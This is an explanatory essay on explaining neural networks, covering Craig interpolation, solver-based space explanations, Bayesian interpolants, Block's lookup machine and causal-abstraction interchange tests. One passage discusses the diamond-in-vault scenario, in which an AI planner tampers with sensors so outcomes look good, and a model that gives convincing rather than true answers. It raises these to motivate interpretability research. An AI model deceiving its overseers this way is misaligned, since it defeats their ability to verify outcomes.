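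Philosophers often claim that facts of one kind depend on facts of another kind but can't be defined in terms of them. For instance, they might say that nobody's mental state could differ unless their physical state did too, but that "hoping for rain" can't be defined in the language of physics. They call this dependence *supervenience*. Van Benthem (2025), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, points out that it closely resembles implicit definability. If supervenience matches implicit definability exactly and the theory is first-order, Beth's theorem implies that an explicit definition exists, even if nobody could write it down. A hidden unit's value depends on the inputs in this way, and for a small network the definition is short.

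### A law for the alarm

To apply Craig's theorem to the alarm, we take Network 1's equations for h1 and h2, together with y = h1 + h2, as the premise. The conclusion is "If x1 = 5 and x2 = 2, the alarm sounds", where "the alarm sounds" means that y is above 1. Besides arithmetic, which both may use, the premise and conclusion share only the terms x1, x2 and y. The hidden units h1 and h2 occur only in the premise, so no interpolant can mention them.

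One interpolant is the law "If x1 exceeds x2 by more than 1, the alarm sounds." The equations entail it, because whenever x1 − x2 is more than 1, h1 is also more than 1, and y is never less than h1. To get from the law to the conclusion, we only need to know that 5 exceeds 2 by 3.

There are infinitely many other interpolants. The following list runs from strong to weak, and each statement entails the next:

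- The output y equals the gap between the readings.
- The alarm sounds whenever the readings differ by more than 1.
- The alarm sounds whenever x1 exceeds x2 by more than 1.
- The alarm sounds whenever x1 is at least 5 and x2 is at most 2.
- The alarm sounds if x1 = 5 and x2 = 2.

The last statement is the conclusion itself. It counts as an interpolant because all its terms also occur in the premise, but it would be absurd to offer it as an explanation of itself. So Craig's theorem alone doesn't provide an explanation. Someone still has to choose among the interpolants. A stronger one covers more cases, but a weaker one may be easier to grasp and check.

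The first statement on the list is the uniform interpolant. Substituting the definitions of the hidden units into the equation for y gives

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) = |x1 − x2|

which is the network's whole input-output function. To see that nothing stronger follows in this vocabulary, take any readings and any output that satisfy y = |x1 − x2|. There are always values of h1 and h2 that fit them and satisfy all three equations. So if the equations entail something about the readings and the output, it must already be true wherever y = |x1 − x2|.

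The difficulty Craig couldn't overcome doesn't arise here, or in any finite network built from layers like these, because each hidden unit has an equation that defines it. If we restrict the readings to the range from 0 to 10, Network 2 has the same uniform interpolant as Network 1. More generally, two models have the same uniform interpolant in the vocabulary of inputs and outputs exactly when they are functionally equivalent. So if the law is proved for one, it holds for the other too. Van Benthem describes this as what an interpolant adds to an ordinary entailment. If the premise is true of one system, and a second system matches the first in the shared vocabulary, then the conclusion is true of the second system too, even if the premise is not.

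All of this takes a few minutes by hand for a three-line network. For larger networks, Kolárik and colleagues use software that can extract interpolants from a solver's proof.

### Interpolants as explanations

In an influential 1948 account, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. This is usually called the deductive-nomological model, and a law used in the deduction is called a *covering law*. For example, a crack in a car's radiator might follow from the laws about water and metal and the facts that the radiator was full and the night was freezing.

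Hintikka and Halonen, in *Interpolation as Explanation* (1999), connected this tradition with Craig's theorem. One of their two claims is that an interpolant explains why a conclusion follows from a premise, because it sums up how the situations described by the premise and conclusion fit together. They restrict this claim to "normalized" interpolants, which are in a standard form. In the alarm example, someone who checks every line of the equations for the readings (5, 2) knows *that* the conclusion follows, but someone who knows the law about the gap can also see what about the equations and the numbers 5 and 2 made it follow.

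Their other claim is about explaining events. Suppose that to explain an event is to derive it from a background theory and some particular facts, and that some of the terms in the description of the event come only from the theory while others come only from the facts. Then, they argue, Craig's theorem applies in two different ways, and gives two explanations and two covering laws. The alarm can illustrate this if we give it a time:

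- **Theory:** At every moment, the equations of Network 1 hold, and the alarm sounds exactly when y is above 1.
- **Facts:** At noon, x1 was 5, x2 was 2, and the technician was at lunch.
- **Event:** The alarm sounded at noon.

The word "alarm" occurs in the theory but not in the facts, and "noon" occurs in the facts but not in the theory. Together, the theory and the facts entail the event.

We can put the theory on one side and everything else on the other. The theory entails "If those were the facts, the alarm sounded at noon." An interpolant has to be a general statement about readings and alarms, such as "At any moment when x1 exceeds x2 by more than 1, the alarm sounds," because it can use only terms that occur on both sides. The hidden units occur only on the theory's side, and noon and the technician occur only on the other. The interpolant is a covering law, and it explains the event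 by picking out the part of the theory that matters.

We can instead put the facts on one side. The facts entail "If the theory is true, the alarm sounded at noon." An interpolant can now mention noon and the readings, but not the alarm, which is absent from the facts, or the technician, who appears only there. The strongest interpolant is "At noon, x1 was 5 and x2 was 2," which explains the event using only the facts that matter. It also leads to a covering law of its own. Because the theory doesn't mention noon, whatever it entails about noon it also entails about every other moment, so "At any moment when x1 is 5 and x2 is 2, the alarm sounds."

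The law from the facts is much narrower than the law from the theory, but this depends on which interpolants we choose. If we had chosen the weaker "At noon, x1 exceeded x2 by more than 1" when starting from the facts, both routes would have led to the same law. An engineer designing a new alarm would probably want the wider law, while someone who was woken by the noise and wants to know what happened would rather have the facts about noon.

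Computer scientists outside this philosophical debate sometimes take the connection between interpolants and explanations for granted. *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (2025) uses "interpolants/explanations" as a single term for statements in the vocabulary that two descriptions share.

### The flagpole and its shadow

In 2005 the journal *Synthese* devoted a double issue to a long paper by Halonen and Hintikka, *Toward a Theory of the Process of Explanation*, and comments from other philosophers. Hitchcock (2005), in *And Away from a Theory of Explanation Itself*, found three good ideas in the paper and admired how it brought them together. But he thought it did little to clarify explanation in science or everyday life, because it kept to the deductive approach, which had counterexamples that philosophers had known about for decades.

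The most famous counterexample is a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a pole 10 metres tall casts a shadow 10 metres long on level ground. We can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains well why the shadow is that long. We can equally well deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun, but this doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall, since it is that tall because somebody built it that way.

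Interpolation doesn't help with this. The law "When the sun is at 45 degrees, a pole and its shadow are equally long" is an interpolant for both deductions. The alarm has the same problem. Given that y is 3, that x2 is 2 and that x1 is the higher reading, the equations entail that x1 is 5. The interpolant "If x1 is the higher reading, it equals x2 plus y" is true, but the output doesn't explain why sensor 1 read 5. The cause may have been a heater left next to the sensor.

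Interpolation does better with another old counterexample, from the philosopher Henry Kyburg. A magician casts a spell on some table salt and puts it in water, and it dissolves. "All salt under a spell dissolves in water" is true, so the deductive model seems to allow the spell into the explanation. If the background theory contains only the law that salt dissolves in water, "spell" occurs only in the facts, so the interpolant cannot contain it, just as it could not contain the technician's lunch. But this works only if the theory is free of irrelevant terms. If the theory contains the law about spells instead of the general law about salt, "spell" belongs to the shared vocabulary and the interpolant will contain it.

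A defender of Hintikka and Halonen could separate their two claims. The flagpole undermines the claim that an interpolant explains why the pole has its height, but not the claim that it explains why the conclusion *follows*. A surveyor who works out the pole's height from its shadow can explain the calculation by pointing out that at 45 degrees the two lengths are equal, even though this proof doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

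For an AI model, we can also rule out the backward explanations simply by requiring that explanations run from inputs to outputs. The inputs come first and the outputs depend on them, so "x1 exceeded x2 by more than 1" can explain the alarm, but the alarm can't explain the reading. This requirement is reasonable, but it comes from knowing how the network runs, not from Craig's theorem. The equation y = |x1 − x2| doesn't supply a direction either, since it can be solved both ways.

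Other contributors wanted larger changes. Schurz (2005) proposed an alternative in *Explanations in science and the logic of why-questions*, and Hintikka and Halonen responded to the symposium in *Explanation: Retrospective Reflections*. Jukka Keränen and Wesley Salmon contributed *Explanatoriness: Cause Versus Craig*. Salmon had long argued that to explain an event is to show the causal processes that led to it. On that view, an explanation of the alarm would have to run in the right direction and also show how the gap between the readings made the alarm sound. In Network 1, the gap did this by raising h1 to 3 while h2 stayed at 0, and the covering law leaves that out.

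## Computing shared-vocabulary explanations for neural networks

The software that extracts interpolants for larger networks is built on an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that takes a formula of logic and arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Engineers already use such solvers to check other programs. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) describes how they cut a program's run in two and ask the solver for an interpolant. This is a statement about the program's variables at the cut, which the first half guarantees and the second half relies on to finish without an error.

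Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to neural networks in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*. They looked for *space explanations*, which, like the logical explanations described earlier, are conditions on the input that guarantee a class.

### From a network to a contradiction

The procedure starts from one input and the class the network gives it. For Network 1 at the readings (5, 2), where the alarm sounds, it goes like this:

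1. Write the network as a formula. Here that means the equations for h1, h2 and y, with each ReLU as an if-then-else: h1 is x1 − x2 if that is above zero, and 0 otherwise.
2. Add the permitted ranges of the inputs, here 0 to 10 for each reading.
3. Add the claim that the output is *not* the class in question, here that y is at most 1. Many readings leave the alarm silent, so the formula still has solutions.
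4. Add the sample input, x1 = 5 and x2 = 2. Now the formula contradicts itself, because the alarm does sound at those readings.
5. Let the solver prove the contradiction.
6. Put the sample on one side and everything from the first three steps on the other, and read an interpolant off the proof.

Here the interpolant follows from the sample and contradicts the other side, "the network runs as described and the alarm stays silent". This is Craig's definition with the conclusion negated. The sample mentions only x1 and x2, so the interpolant can't mention the hidden units or y. Any permitted readings that satisfy the interpolant must set off the alarm, because the interpolant rules out the alarm staying silent when the network runs as described.

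### Reading the explanation off the proof

If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that we can prove the contradiction with a single sum. We multiply each inequality by a suitable non-negative number and add the results, so that every variable cancels and a false statement remains, such as 0 ≤ −2.

The alarm needs only six inequalities, each with weight 1.

| Side | Inequality | Reason |
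|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 ≤ x1 − 5 | x1 is 5 |
| Input | 0 ≤ 2 − x2 | x2 is 2 |
| Network | 0 ≤ h1 − x1 + x2 | a ReLU is never below its argument |
| Network | 0 ≤ h2 | a ReLU is never below zero |
| Network | 0 ≤ y − h1 − h2 | y is h1 + h2 |
| Network | 0 ≤ 1 − y | the alarm is silent |

All six rows add up to 0 ≤ −2. The two input rows add up to 0 ≤ x1 − x2 − 3, so one interpolant is "x1 − x2 is at least 3". The four network rows add up to 0 ≤ 1 − x1 + x2, so if the alarm is silent, x1 − x2 is at most 1. The opposite, "x1 − x2 is above 1", is therefore another interpolant. It is a weaker statement, so it covers more readings and is more useful as an explanation.

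The hidden units in the network rows had to cancel, as a short proof by Rümmer shows. The whole sum is a constant, so any variable left over from one side must cancel against the same variable on the other side, which means both sides mention it. Sometimes a variable within one side cancels only when the inequalities are given the right weights. In Rümmer's example, one side contains y ≥ 1 and z ≥ x + 2y + 2, and only that side mentions y. Counting the first inequality twice removes y and leaves z ≥ x + 4.

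*A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) describes the same operation geometrically, as finding a flat surface that separates two regions. On a plot of the readings, the sample is a point and the silent readings form a diagonal band. The line x1 − x2 = 3 passes through the point, and the line x1 − x2 = 1 runs along the edge of the band. Any parallel line between these two also separates the regions, and one of the algorithms Labbaf and colleagues use has a setting for where to place it.

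The alarm is unusually easy because the proof needs only lower bounds on the hidden units. In general, a solver has to consider each ReLU in two cases, above zero and not above zero, and find a contradiction in both. For cases on the network side, Rümmer's rule joins their interpolants with "and". If we split h1 this way, the interpolant is "x1 − x2 is above 0" for the case where h1 is zero and "x1 − x2 is above 1" for the case where h1 is above zero. Together they amount to "x1 − x2 is above 1", as before.

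This explanation doesn't cover readings like (2, 5), where the second sensor is higher. Starting from that sample gives "x2 − x1 is above 1". Space explanations for the same class can be joined with "or". Joining these two gives "the readings differ by more than 1", which covers every case in which the alarm sounds.

### Fixed values and ranges

Most earlier work on proved explanations used simpler forms. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the output, none of which can be left out. In an earlier example, a job and a good loan history guaranteed approval, so they form an abductive explanation. An *interval explanation* gives each of these features a range instead of a single value.

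*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a grading program. A student's score is either a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%), or the mark for an optional project, whichever is higher. A score of at least 7 earns a B, and 9 or more earns an A. One student has 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for the homework and 8 for the project, and gets a B. An abductive explanation is that the quiz mark was 5 and the project mark was 8. The project mark guarantees at least a B, and with 5 in the quiz, even perfect exam and homework marks would bring the average only to 8.5. The student learns much more from the interval version, which is that the quiz mark was between 0 and 6.6 and the project mark was between 7 and 8.8.

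Neither form works well for the alarm. If we fix x1 at 5 and let x2 vary, x2 might also be 5, and then the alarm would be silent. Fixing only x2 has the same problem. So the only abductive explanation at (5, 2) is that x1 was 5 and x2 was 2, which just repeats the sample.

Ranges do better, but they depend on which feature we widen first:

- Starting with x1 gives "x1 is above 3 and x2 is at most 2".
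- Starting with x2 gives "x1 is at least 5 and x2 is below 4".

On the plane of readings, these are rectangles with areas of 14 and 20, while "x1 − x2 is above 1" covers a triangle with an area of 40.5. Neither rectangle contains (9, 7), although the alarm sounds there for the same reason as at (5, 2). The alarm depends on the difference between the readings, which a list of separate ranges can't express.

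### The heart-attack experiment

Labbaf and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units to sort patients into high and low risk of a heart attack, using a dataset of 303 patients with 13 features such as age and cholesterol. The table gives averages per explanation. A feature counts as relaxed if the explanation no longer fixes it at the patient's value, and a term is one equation or inequality. The interpolation method is the one that gave "x1 − x2 is above 1" for the alarm.

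| Method | Features relaxed | Terms | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Interval, starting from abductive | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Interpolation, starting from abductive | 100% | 45.3 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Interpolation, starting from interval | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 |

Interpolation was the fastest because it needs only one proof, while the other methods call the solver again each time they try to free or widen a feature. The interval results deserve some caution because Labbaf and colleagues wrote their own neural-network version of a method published for decision trees, and strictly limited how many times it could try to widen a range. Relaxing every feature also doesn't necessarily cover the most patients. When interpolation and intervals were compared for the same patient, neither region contained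 the other. Interpolation was guaranteed to produce a larger region only when it started from the interval explanation.

The drawback is that fifty-one inequalities are hard to read. That number equals the network's 50 hidden units plus its one rival class. A second network, which estimated obesity levels, had 40 hidden units and six rival classes, and its explanations averaged about 46 terms. A third had 200 hidden units and nine rival classes, and most of the algorithms produced explanations averaging 209 terms. This pattern suggests that a typical explanation contains one inequality for each hidden unit, stating in terms of the inputs whether that unit is above zero, plus one for each rival class. If so, the explanation doesn't name the hidden units but still has roughly the structure of the hidden layer.

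Many of these inequalities are unnecessary. For the alarm, the full list would be "x1 − x2 is above 0", "x2 − x1 is at most 0" and "x1 − x2 is above 1", and the last one implies the others. Labbaf and colleagues removed terms the proof did not need. With the algorithm that gave "x1 − x2 is at least 3" for the alarm, thorough pruning cut the heart-attack explanations from 51 terms to an average of 3.8, few enough to read easily, but raised the average time from 0.04 seconds to almost 17 seconds.

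Pruning became impractical on larger networks. On the obesity network, thorough pruning exceeded the limit of two hours per dataset for every algorithm, although a lighter version finished and removed a few terms. The third network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images. Even the lighter pruning ran out of time on this network for every algorithm but one, whose explanations it left unchanged. The algorithm designed to give the weakest, and so most general, explanations produced an average of 67,330.6 terms per image, far too many to read.

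A user can also ask for a narrower explanation, fixing 11 of the 13 features at a patient's values and explaining how the output depends on the other two. In one case, the network predicted high risk as age went up and blood pressure went down. Labbaf and colleagues give this as an example of a relation that resembles a real-world phenomenon, though doctors usually worry about *high* blood pressure. The proof guarantees that the network behaves this way in that slice of the data, even if the network has learned something false about hearts.

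### Fixing the hidden units

The 2025 interpolation method scales well with the number of inputs but poorly with the number of layers. Labbaf and colleagues compared it with VeriX, a tool for abductive explanations that makes one query per feature. When they enlarged the images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, VeriX slowed down sharply and interpolation hardly did. Interpolation slowed down more when they increased the number of hidden layers from one to four, because each ReLU has two cases and the number of combinations multiplies in a deep network.

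In September 2026, Kolárik and colleagues published a way around this. They first run the network on the sample and record which hidden units are above zero. They can then *guide* the solver to try the recorded case first for each unit while still allowing the other, or *fix* a unit by removing the other case from the formula. Fixing makes the proof much easier, but the proof then holds only where the unit stays in the recorded case, so they add that condition to the explanation.

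At (5, 2), h1 is above zero and h2 is not. Fixing both units in these states turns Network 1 into y = x1 − x2, with no ReLU left, under the conditions that x1 − x2 is above 0 and x2 − x1 is at most 0. The solver then has only one case to handle, and the result is again "x1 − x2 is above 1". In a deeper network, fixing the earlier layers also makes each later unit's sum a linear function of the inputs, so the added conditions can always be written using only the inputs.

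The method therefore relies heavily on the network's internals to find an explanation in terms of inputs alone, and the internals can affect which explanation it finds. Network 2 gives the same outputs, but all three of its hidden units are above zero at (5, 2), and two of them copy the readings. Fixing those two adds the conditions that x1 and x2 are above 0. The explanation becomes "x1 − x2 is above 1 and x2 is above 0", which needlessly excludes readings such as (5, 0). Both explanations are true of both networks, but someone who sees only the explanations might think that the networks behave differently when a sensor reads zero.

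Kolárik and colleagues tested their method on image networks with up to 14 hidden layers and medical ones with up to 8, mostly with 50 units per layer. The 2025 method never finished on networks with more than four layers. Guiding helped a lot. Fixing every unit was fastest on the medical data and traffic-sign images, but it sometimes timed out on deep networks for the other two image datasets. A hybrid was usually the best or second best. It finds a slightly altered input that the network puts in a different class, then fixes every unit except those that switch between the two inputs. VeriX was still slightly faster on the heart-attack data.

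On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, fixing all the units gave wider explanations than guiding alone, even though each fixed unit adds a condition. Every explanation found by guiding alone lay inside the one found by fixing all the units. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the region where no unit switches is still large, and that interpolation generalises more easily when the constraints are simple. This result is for one of the more cautious interpolation algorithms. With more general ones, the regions often overlapped without either containing the other.

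A single explanation from the new method can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. A hundred megabytes of text is about as long as a hundred long novels. Kolárik and colleagues reply that the size doesn't prevent interpretation, because other software can use the formula to answer questions in seconds, such as how much each pixel of an image could darken without changing the class. That is useful, but people then learn from the answers, and the formula is more like a database than an explanation.

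### Interpolants over a hidden layer

The explanations become much shorter if they may mention hidden units and don't have to be certain. Kenneth McMillan, who had earlier introduced interpolation into the checking of hardware, proposed this in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*. A Bayesian interpolant replaces each "implies" with "makes probable". For a premise A, a conclusion B and a required probability α, it is a statement I in a chosen vocabulary such that

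P(I given A) ≥ α and P(B given I) ≥ α

Here A is the input image and B is the network's answer. Precision and recall measure how good I is. Its *precision* is how often the network answers B when I is true, and its *recall* is the share of B answers for which I is true. For Network 1 at (5, 2), "h1 is above 1" would have a precision of 100%. If all readings were equally likely, its recall would be 50%, because the other half of the alarms come from h2.

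McMillan tested the idea on a network that recognises MNIST digits, using a layer of 4,732 hidden units. His algorithm looks for the threshold on one unit that best predicts the network's answer, then adds more thresholds until the precision is high enough. For ten images that the network classified as a seven, the interpolants needed an average of 3.2 conditions, each on one unit. When these conditions held, the network answered seven 98% of the time (the precision), but they held for only 12% of the images it classified as a seven (the recall).

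A condition on three hidden units means little to most people, so McMillan translated it back into pixels. Each unit in that layer depends on a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, and his algorithm searched only the relevant patches. The resulting explanations used an average of 12.4 of the 784 pixels. For a seven, they typically used the corner at the upper right and a dark area above and to the left of the strokes. Over 1,000 images, recall averaged only 0.5%, and about half of the explanations fitted none of the 40,000 held-out test images. The rest had an average precision of 99.6%. In this experiment, translating the explanations into pixels made them easier to understand but far less general.

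McMillan warns that these explanations are statistical, not causal. The three units might only be correlated with the answer, and the network might reach it through other units. He sees the predictive power of so few units as a sign that the network stores the same information many times over, so the units in the explanation quite possibly aren't the ones that matter most.

### The distance to language models

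The largest networks in these experiments have 200 units in each hidden layer and little more than a million weights. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, and some newer models have over a trillion.

This approach faces obstacles besides size. Farkas' lemma applies to linear inequalities, and a ReLU network is linear once we know which units are above zero. Language models also multiply activations by one another, so knowing which units are above zero doesn't make them linear. Kolárik and colleagues say that their method could put linear bounds around such functions, but their experiments covered only ReLU networks. Text also suits this approach poorly, because there is nothing between "cat" and "dog" for a range to include.

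Newer work on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, has narrower aims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check claims about circuits extracted from a transformer, and explicitly doesn't attempt to verify whole language models. One such claim is that a circuit makes the same decisions as a short reference program on every input in a stated domain. If the claim is false, the solver can return a counterexample. The paper also recommends designing or modifying models to make such claims easier to check.

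## The view that an explanation must name the internal mechanism

A solver can prove that the alarm sounds whenever the readings differ by more than 1, and this law is true of both alarm networks. But Network 1 and Network 2 reach their outputs by different steps, so people who hold the third view object that a law true of both leaves out how either works. Philosophers argued about this in the case of minds long before the question came up for neural networks.

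### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defends psychologism, the claim that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He argues against a behaviourist definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. His counterexample is the lookup machine, which appeared earlier as an objection to Dennett.

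English has a finite number of words, so there are finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing all the ones in which one party's replies are sensible. A judge then types a sentence, A, to a machine that stores the list. The machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on for the hour. The machine has the capacity the behaviourist requires, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

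He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and uses each one's moves against the other. People would think Jones a genius until they found out how he did it.

Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies rule out intelligence. He doesn't require a thinker to work the way humans do, and he would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information very differently.

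An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block takes 10^15 as a rough number of meaningful 20-word sentences and assumes that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the behaviourist is offering an account of what intelligence *is*, and that one logically possible counterexample refutes such an account even if it is physically impossible. He also thinks a smaller version might be feasible. The programmers could use Basic English, which has only 850 words, and could aim only to match ordinary people, who get bored and misread questions. But he admits that these measures only postpone the point at which the machine becomes too large to build.

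A behaviourist could instead redefine intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block points out that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. The same applies to the earlier reply that any real system behaving this well must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. For example, a machine whose programmers finished last year can't discuss this week's news. Block had already considered this case and answered that an intelligent person can be ignorant of the news too.

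Block's conclusion is about intelligence, and applying it to explanation takes another step. "It gave that answer because it understood the question" is true of a thinker and false of the lookup machine, even when their answers match. So an explanation that appeals to understanding is partly about internal processing. But Block's argument doesn't apply to an explanation that only describes which replies follow which remarks.

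### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further. They define mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation is about the neural network, not the system around it. Reading a chatbot's chain of thought gives a system-level explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field settled on networks for historical reasons, and that someone could explain whole systems mechanistically too. The restriction to networks is limiting because people deal with systems. If a chatbot runs its network many times and chooses among the answers, an explanation of the network alone may not account for what the chatbot does.

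*Ontic* is a philosophers' word for explanations that name only things that really exist. Suppose someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This goes step by step, but there is no aether. With a neural network, it is harder to say what exists. Everyone agrees that the activations are there, but do they really represent anything? Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. In Network 1, the hidden unit h1 meets all of them as a representation of how far x1 exceeds x2:

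- **Information:** The activation correlates with what it represents. Here, h1 is 3 whenever x1 is higher by 3.
- **Use:** The network relies on the activation. If we set h1 to zero at the readings (5, 2), the output falls from 3 to 0 and the alarm goes silent.
- **Misrepresentation:** The activation can be wrong, and the network then makes the corresponding mistake. If we set h1 to 3 when both sensors read 4, the alarm sounds as if sensor 1 were higher by 3.

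A *causal-mechanistic* explanation follows the causes from beginning to end without gaps. For example, heat lengthens a metal rod by making its atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" doesn't qualify, because it names real things but gives no steps. Covering laws, such as "The metal rod got longer because metals expand when heated," don't qualify either, even where they escape the counterexamples that Hitchcock used against deductive explanation. Nor do correlations or explanations by purpose, such as "The heart exists to pump blood."

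An explanation is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "The network somehow senses danger" isn't falsifiable, because it is compatible with any activations. "h1 is the amount by which x1 exceeds x2" would be false if h1 were 4 when x1 is 5 and x2 is 2.

An explanation that meets all four conditions can still be inaccurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's activations, layer by layer. An explanation of Network 2 that described the steps of Network 1 would give the right output for every permitted pair of readings. But for the readings (2, 5), it would predict hidden units at 0 and 3, when Network 2's are at 0, 2 and 5.

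They also argue that behavioural explanations are too weak for high-stakes decisions. There are too many possible inputs to describe individually, so a behavioural explanation must leave some out or group them, and it may fail on unfamiliar cases. They imagine an AI system that tells someone to buy a stock. A good track record is one reason to follow the advice, but the buyer may also want to know whether the advice is based on the company's finances, especially if the system might have aims of its own. Sullivan's argument about Deep Patient suggests that the buyer could investigate the company instead of the network. This is only a partial answer, because the buyer has to be able to judge the company, and people often consult an AI system because they can't.

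### The same picture for a different reason

In AI safety, the case for internal explanations usually starts from the fact that a system can produce the same output for different reasons. A simple example is a test for whether a number n is prime. We raise another number x to the power n, divide by n, and check that the remainder is the same as when we divide x itself by n. Every prime passes. With n = 7 and x = 2, for instance, 2^7 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2. But 561 also passes for every x, although it is 3 × 11 × 17. A program that runs this test gives the same output for 7 and 561, even though 7 passes because it is prime and 561 passes for some other reason.

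*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more worrying case, in which a model learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program looks for actions that lead to predictions people like. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, so that the footage looks good even though the real outcome is not.

The standard illustration is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts that in an hour the camera will still show the diamond. This could be because nobody will touch it, or because a thief will replace it with a perfect fake between two frames of video, and the predicted picture is the same in both cases. A model that predicts such pictures well may have to work out which of these will happen, so the fact the owner cares about, whether the real diamond will still be there, may be somewhere in its activations.

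Christiano calls facts like this *inaccessible information*. Roughly, information is accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that provides the checkable information would also provide it. We can check a prediction of what Alice will say next by waiting to hear it, so that information is accessible. Her thoughts may be inaccessible, even if the model predicts her words by modelling her thoughts. Training the model to tell us what she is thinking may not help, because it could earn the same reward by working out which answer we would find most convincing.

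One proposed solution is to explain how the model comes to predict a diamond in ordinary cases, and then check whether the same explanation covers each new case. If it doesn't, something unusual is happening, even though the picture looks normal. This would require a definition of "explanation" precise enough for a computer to apply, and a way to find such explanations in large models. Unusual reasons can also be good ones. If a new drug cures a patient, the patient looks healthy on camera because they are healthy, as we want, but they are healthy for a new reason.

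A defender of input-output explanations can reply that the inputs differ in the two cases. The planned actions are part of the input, and only one plan includes a fake diamond, so a rule about inputs could tell the cases apart. But the rule would need a term like "tampering", and the worry is about plans too complicated for people to recognise tampering when they read them.

### Swapping activations between runs

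Researchers often use a theory called *causal abstraction* to test a hypothesis about the steps a network goes through. They express the hypothesis as a simpler causal model and compare the network with it. In the main test, called an *interchange intervention*, they record an activation while running the network on one input, then paste it in while running the network on another. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change in the way the simpler model predicts.

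The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores the result in a certain hidden unit, and then adds the third. If so, the unit should hold 4 + 5 = 9 when the input is 4, 5, 6. Copying that activation into the run on 1, 3, 5 should then change the output from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. If the unit held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the output would change to 1 + 11 = 12. The network adds correctly either way, so we can't tell from its ordinary outputs which hypothesis is right.

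We can apply the same test to Network 1 by copying activations from its run on the readings (9, 3), where h1 is 6 and h2 is 0, into its run on the readings (2, 5), where h1 is 0 and h2 is 3.

| Copied from (9, 3) into (2, 5) | h1 | h2 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| h1 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 6 |

One hypothesis is that the network computes how far sensor 1 is above sensor 2 and how far sensor 2 is above sensor 1, then adds the two. This hypothesis correctly predicts that copying the first amount will give 6 + 3 = 9 and that copying the second will give 0 + 0 = 0.

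Another hypothesis is that the network finds the higher and lower readings and subtracts one from the other. This also gives the right output for every permitted pair of readings. But it predicts that copying the higher reading will give 9 − 2 = 7, and none of the swaps in the table gives 7. No mixture of h1 and h2 encodes the higher reading either, since (5, 2) and (6, 3) have different higher readings but produce the same activations. The hypothesis is therefore wrong about Network 1, and nobody could have discovered this from the readings and alarms alone.

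The swap that gave 9 put the network in a state that no real readings could produce, because h1 and h2 are never both above zero in normal use. A critic might object to this, but the two hypotheses make the same predictions about every normal run, so only an abnormal run can tell them apart.

Researchers repeat such swaps over many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps in which the network's output matches the prediction. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a model can have perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs and still fall short on this measure. A large model has too many possible sets of activations to test them all, so researchers use methods that need less computation to pick likely candidates. They can also train a network from the start to match the predictions when activations are swapped, which gives it the structure they want so they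 don't have to search for it.

### When more than one mechanism passes

Network 2 raises a problem for the mechanists. Its output is y = 2·g1 − g2 + g3, where g1 is how far x1 exceeds x2 (or zero) and g2 and g3 copy the readings. We can describe this in two ways:

- The network doubles the amount by which sensor 1 is above sensor 2, then subtracts the difference x1 − x2.
- The network finds the higher reading, which is always g1 + g3, and the lower reading, which is always g2 − g1, and subtracts.

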